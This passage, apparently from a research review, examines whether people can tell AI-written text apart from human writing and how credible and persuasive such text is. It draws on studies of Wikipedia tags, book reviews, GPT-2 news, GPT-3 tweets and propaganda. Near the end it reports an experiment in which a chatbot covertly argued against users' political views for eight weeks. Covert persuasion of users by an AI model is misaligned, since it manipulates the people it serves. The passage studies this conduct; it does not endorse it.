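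The newest models' prose still contains signs that an AI wrote it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that leading AI models can now identify AI prose about as well as specialised detectors. Nobody has yet shown whether experienced human readers can see the same signs.

### Accusations outside experiments

People also accuse texts of being AI-generated without a researcher asking them to. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues collected the 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors placed on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026. They also asked 74 high school and undergraduate students in Vermont what makes writing seem AI-generated. The study did not check who or what had written the text, so it shows which cues people use but not whether the cues work.

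The students associated AI with a neutral tone, a lack of emotion and a "refusal to commit to an opinion". The Wikipedia editors had the opposite complaint, describing a "promotional tone" or writing that was "too enthusiastic". Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to text that didn't suit its setting, since students expect feeling from one another and an encyclopedia is supposed to have none.

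Both groups could be right. A model that wrote in the same pleasant, balanced way everywhere would seem cold in a conversation and gushing in an encyclopedia. But a person who doesn't know the conventions would raise the same suspicion, such as a new Wikipedia editor whose article about their home town reads like a tourist brochure.

The students also contradicted one another, much as readers had in the Clark study five years earlier. Some thought errors were a sign of AI, and others thought the absence of errors was. One student said AI writing had both extremely formal grammar and many grammatical errors. Over 90% nevertheless believed they could at least sometimes tell whether a text was written by AI.

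Wikipedia's editors increasingly rely on each other's judgement. In December 2025, about 80% of the reasons they gave for tagging text as suspected AI named a feature of the text. By September 2026, under 20% did, and more than 80% cited a source outside the text, often the site's noticeboard for suspected AI writing. Three editors placed about 70% of all the tags, but the trend remains without them. Pooling suspicions this way could correct one editor's bad heuristic or spread it to the others.

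Some accusations of AI writing in book reviews are certainly false. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers three stars or fewer, and found 36 that clearly accused a book of being AI-generated. Seven offered no evidence, and the others most often cited the style of the prose or shallow content. Two of the accused books came out in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. Their reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean formulaic.

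Reviewers also suspected AI writing far more often when a book's subject brought AI to mind. They voiced this suspicion in 35% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI and in no more than 6% in any other category. Some of that difference may be justified, since many of the books about generative AI are self-published and may contain more AI text.

Some of the more convincing accusations relied on evidence other than the prose. One reviewer of a book on herbs complained that its photographs showed the wrong plants and that its author did not exist.

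## Credibility, persuasion and misinformation

A herb guide with photographs of the wrong plants is dangerous whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Failing to recognise AI-written text makes misinformation worse only if readers would have doubted the text had they known its source. The first large study of AI-written news did not examine that question and instead measured how credible readers found the text.

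### The GPT-2 news experiments

Kreps, McCain and Brundage ran three experiments in 2019 to test whether GPT-2 could write believable news and change people's views on policy. They published the results in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), which some later work cites by its 2022 print date. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the model.

In the first experiment, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk read either a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship or a story that began with up to 90 words from the article and continued with text made up by GPT-2. The researchers tested versions of the model with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on 501, 507 and 504 people respectively. Readers found the stories from the two larger models about as credible as the Times article, and one version scored higher.

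The researchers picked the GPT-2 stories by hand, keeping those with the fewest errors, because they wanted to know what a propagandist with some time and good English could achieve. They compared eleven of these stories with a single real article and had only 100 to 125 readers for each, so one story could have come out ahead by luck. The selection was also less strict than it sounds, because two of the errors that the supplement to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* lists as grounds for exclusion appear in stories that readers saw, both from the smallest model. One story says that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, "is the initials of North Korean leader Kim Jong Un's father". The other says a real congressman heads a committee that doesn't exist.

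In the second experiment, 1,506 people each read one of nine texts about a caravan of migrants heading for the US border. Three were real articles, from the Huffington Post on the left, the Associated Press in the centre and Fox News on the right. Another three were stories GPT-2 generated from the first sentence of each article, and the last three were the same stories with a disclaimer on top. Two people had ranked GPT-2's attempts and chosen the best, but the chosen stories were still odd. The centrist one shifts from the Mexican border to a meeting held by the president of Ukraine.

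Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the news in general and of the GPT-2 stories, and the disclaimer lowered their belief in the stories more. The disclaimer had less effect on women, who were almost 10% more likely than men to find a story credible despite it. Which text people read had little effect on their opinions about immigration levels and a border wall.

That last result is weaker evidence against persuasion than it seems. Every group read a story about the caravan, so the researchers could compare the stories with each other but not with reading no story. The first experiment was better in this respect because people gave their opinion of North Korea before and after reading.

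In the third experiment, the researchers no longer chose which stories readers saw. They generated 300 stories with each model, used a short program to remove advertisements and unfinished endings, and showed readers a random 200 of them. The three groups had 203, 199 and 207 readers. Average credibility, on a ten-point index that also covered believability, accuracy and clarity, was 6.65 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.93 for the largest. This experiment did not include a human-written story for comparison.

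### What the credibility ratings can show

Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text", but none of the three questionnaires included a question about who or what wrote the story. Only readers who saw the disclaimer had much reason to think about AI. The ratings therefore measure how credible readers found the stories, not whether they could identify the source.

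When Clark and colleagues did ask lay readers whether a person or GPT-2 had written a text, the readers were right 57.9% of the time. The texts were different, but that result suggests people had a little of the ability to tell the two apart that Kreps and colleagues said they largely lacked. Their first experiment supports the narrower claim that readers found hand-picked GPT-2 stories about as believable as one article in the Times.

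Readers in the third experiment also explained their ratings, and many pointed out flaws in a story they had called credible. Readers may therefore notice a valid cue without disbelieving the story, let alone suspecting that a machine wrote it.

Kreps and colleagues expected larger models to bring only small gains in credibility, because the averages rose so slowly with size. Small gains add up when models grow quickly, though. GPT-3 was over a hundred times the size of the largest GPT-2, and it would have scored about 7.9 if the same trend had continued. But the averages are a weak basis for forecasting, because the supplement reports a difference between the score distributions of the smallest and middle models that is hard to reconcile with averages only 0.07 points apart.

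The forecast also covered only how believable a news story seems, and hand-picked GPT-2 stories had little room to improve because they already matched the Times article. Other abilities had much more room to improve. Lay readers' accuracy at spotting AI-written text fell to chance with GPT-3. By March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had reported that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

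### Judging the source and judging the truth

Few researchers have asked the same readers both who wrote a text and whether it was true. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people both questions about 220 tweets on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users wrote half the tweets and GPT-3 wrote the other half, and half of each set were false.

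People recognised 37% of GPT-3's tweets as AI-written and wrongly flagged 37% of the human ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They were much better at judging whether a tweet was true, though their accuracy depended somewhat on the source. They correctly accepted 84% of GPT-3's true tweets, compared with 72% of the true tweets that people had written. They correctly rejected 89% of GPT-3's false tweets and 92% of the human ones.

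The second difference is the worrying one, because readers believed 11% of the false tweets written by GPT-3, compared with 8% of those written by people. But GPT-3's advantage on true tweets was four times as large, so its fluency helped accurate information more than falsehoods. Many of the false claims were also well known, and the participants were well educated. Readers can reject a claim that the Earth is flat without examining the tweet closely.

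People may do much worse with unfamiliar claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. Whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

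People who recognise AI text may still protect themselves by trusting it less. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, looked for this effect among 99 Polish students. Each student read a conversation, written entirely by GPT-4, in which someone asked an AI assistant for advice on exercise and mental health. One version was accurate, another contained the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and a third contained the claim that the electromagnetic fields of muscles realign the nerves.

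About 62% of the students realised that the conversation involved an AI. On a seven-point scale, they rated its credibility at 4.11 on average, close to the 4.18 from students who thought both speakers were human. The content made a much larger difference, with the accurate version scoring 5.30 and the two false ones 3.73 and 3.36.

With so few students, the true difference in credibility ratings between those who spotted the AI and those who didn't could be about 0.7 points in either direction. The students also rated credibility before anyone asked them about the source, so some may not have thought about AI until after they had given their rating. Since nobody assigned students to know or not know the source, the comparison can't establish how knowing it would affect their ratings. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that better source judgement would protect people from false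 health claims.

### Propaganda and persuasion

Kreps and colleagues found that reading a GPT-2 story barely changed people's policy views, but Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, found large effects with GPT-3. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably backed by Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans how much they agreed with the main claim of each article. Every participant read articles on two topics and answered the questions on the other four without reading anything. The answers given without reading provided the comparison that the caravan experiment lacked.

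| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

The last row probably overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness. Goldstein and colleagues chose the best GPT-3 articles using the same answers that they then averaged, which favored articles that happened to reach agreeable readers. They made no such selection among the original propaganda articles.

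The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different kinds of opinion. Most Americans already had a view on immigration, and one article about a caravan is unlikely to change it. Far fewer would have had a view on whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall, one of the claims in the propaganda study. An article can quite easily convince readers of a claim like that, at least for the few minutes before they answer the survey question. Goldstein and colleagues didn't measure how long the belief lasted.

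They also did not report asking whether readers suspected AI. But the original propaganda, which was written by people, was slightly more persuasive than GPT-3's unselected articles. This limits how much of the effect could depend on readers not realizing that AI wrote the articles. GPT-3 therefore gave propagandists no persuasive advantage, though it could offer them cheaper writing of about the same quality.

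A Russian influence operation seems to have used GPT-3 to increase its output. Its website DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet, mostly copied articles from other sites until September 2023, when it began having GPT-3 rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, found that the site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day, on a wider range of subjects. They left the two months before the change out of the comparison because the site had been publishing less then. They couldn't rule out that the operators had also hired more staff or changed their plans in some other way.

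Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before and after the website's switch to AI. Both sets made people more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the website equally credible in both periods. Some of the AI-written articles on the site contained signs of their origin, including a statement in one that GPT-3 had generated it and notes in others explaining that the tone was critical of American support for Ukraine.

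In a study of conversations rather than articles, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems shifted people's policy views 4.6 percentage points more than champion debaters did. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess, so the experiment can't show whether judgements about the source mattered. Participants did rate how human their partner seemed, and one result suggests that seeming human was not what made the AI persuasive. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a debater's speed, participants rated it as more human, but it was less persuasive and did no better than the debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

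Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The setting matters at least as much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. This study also didn't test whether people can recognise AI-written text, because participants knew they were using a chatbot. Concealing the chatbot's purpose did not make it persuasive, perhaps because the subject seldom came up and people met few of its arguments.

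AI-generated disinformation also extends beyond written text. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 cases, including 58 that misrepresented what prominent politicians had done or believed. Those 58 most often involved faked video or audio.

### Proposed responses

Gains from feedback and from regular work with AI text suggest that teaching readers better cues can help them judge whether a text was written by AI. The Polish health study gives little reason to expect that such teaching would also reduce belief in false claims. Lessons about persuasion may be a better use of the time. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success with a brief lesson of this kind.

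With a label, readers don't have to judge for themselves whether AI wrote a text. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points. The effect was the same whether a label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most people believed the label.

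Kreps and colleagues found that a disclaimer lowered credibility for some readers, but the disclaimer warned of false information and doctored images as well as AI. Readers may have reacted to the warning about falsehood rather than the mention of AI. The researchers also didn't put the disclaimer on the real articles, so they couldn't measure how much it would have reduced belief in a true story.

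That drawback could be considerable if labels did make people distrust AI text. GPT-3's true tweets were easier to recognise as true than true tweets written by Twitter users, and a label that made people doubt everything from an AI would remove that benefit. Labels are also a weak defence against false text, because the people spreading it have to agree to add them.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the same weakness. Under it, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Publishers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so many newspapers that use AI will not need to label their articles. The operators of sites like DC Weekly would presumably ignore the rule. Rządeczka and colleagues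 argue that such laws should address the content of health advice as well as its source, because the harm comes from the false advice.

Jakesch and colleagues proposed that AI systems should write with a recognisable accent, which would make the label part of the wording, so that nobody could remove it by deleting a line. No experiment appears to have tested a deliberate accent. The words that chatbots overuse have acted as an accidental one, which helped experienced readers recognise AI text but sometimes misled them. A deliberate accent would have to persist when users asked the model to write differently. Anyone running a model on their own computers could also train it to drop the accent, and once readers had learned to expect one, AI text without it would seem more human than before.

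Automated detectors don't depend on the writer's cooperation, and programs were already better than people at spotting GPT-2's text. But when AI-written text is rare, a detector's false flags can outnumber its correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the human ones. It will flag 95 AI articles and 198 human ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong. A platform could use those results to decide what to check first, but it couldn't fairly remove every flagged article.

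Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would have let through all six original propaganda articles, because people wrote them. Goldstein and colleagues recommend more research on finding the fake accounts and websites that propagandists use to reach readers. Finding them would work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the articles.
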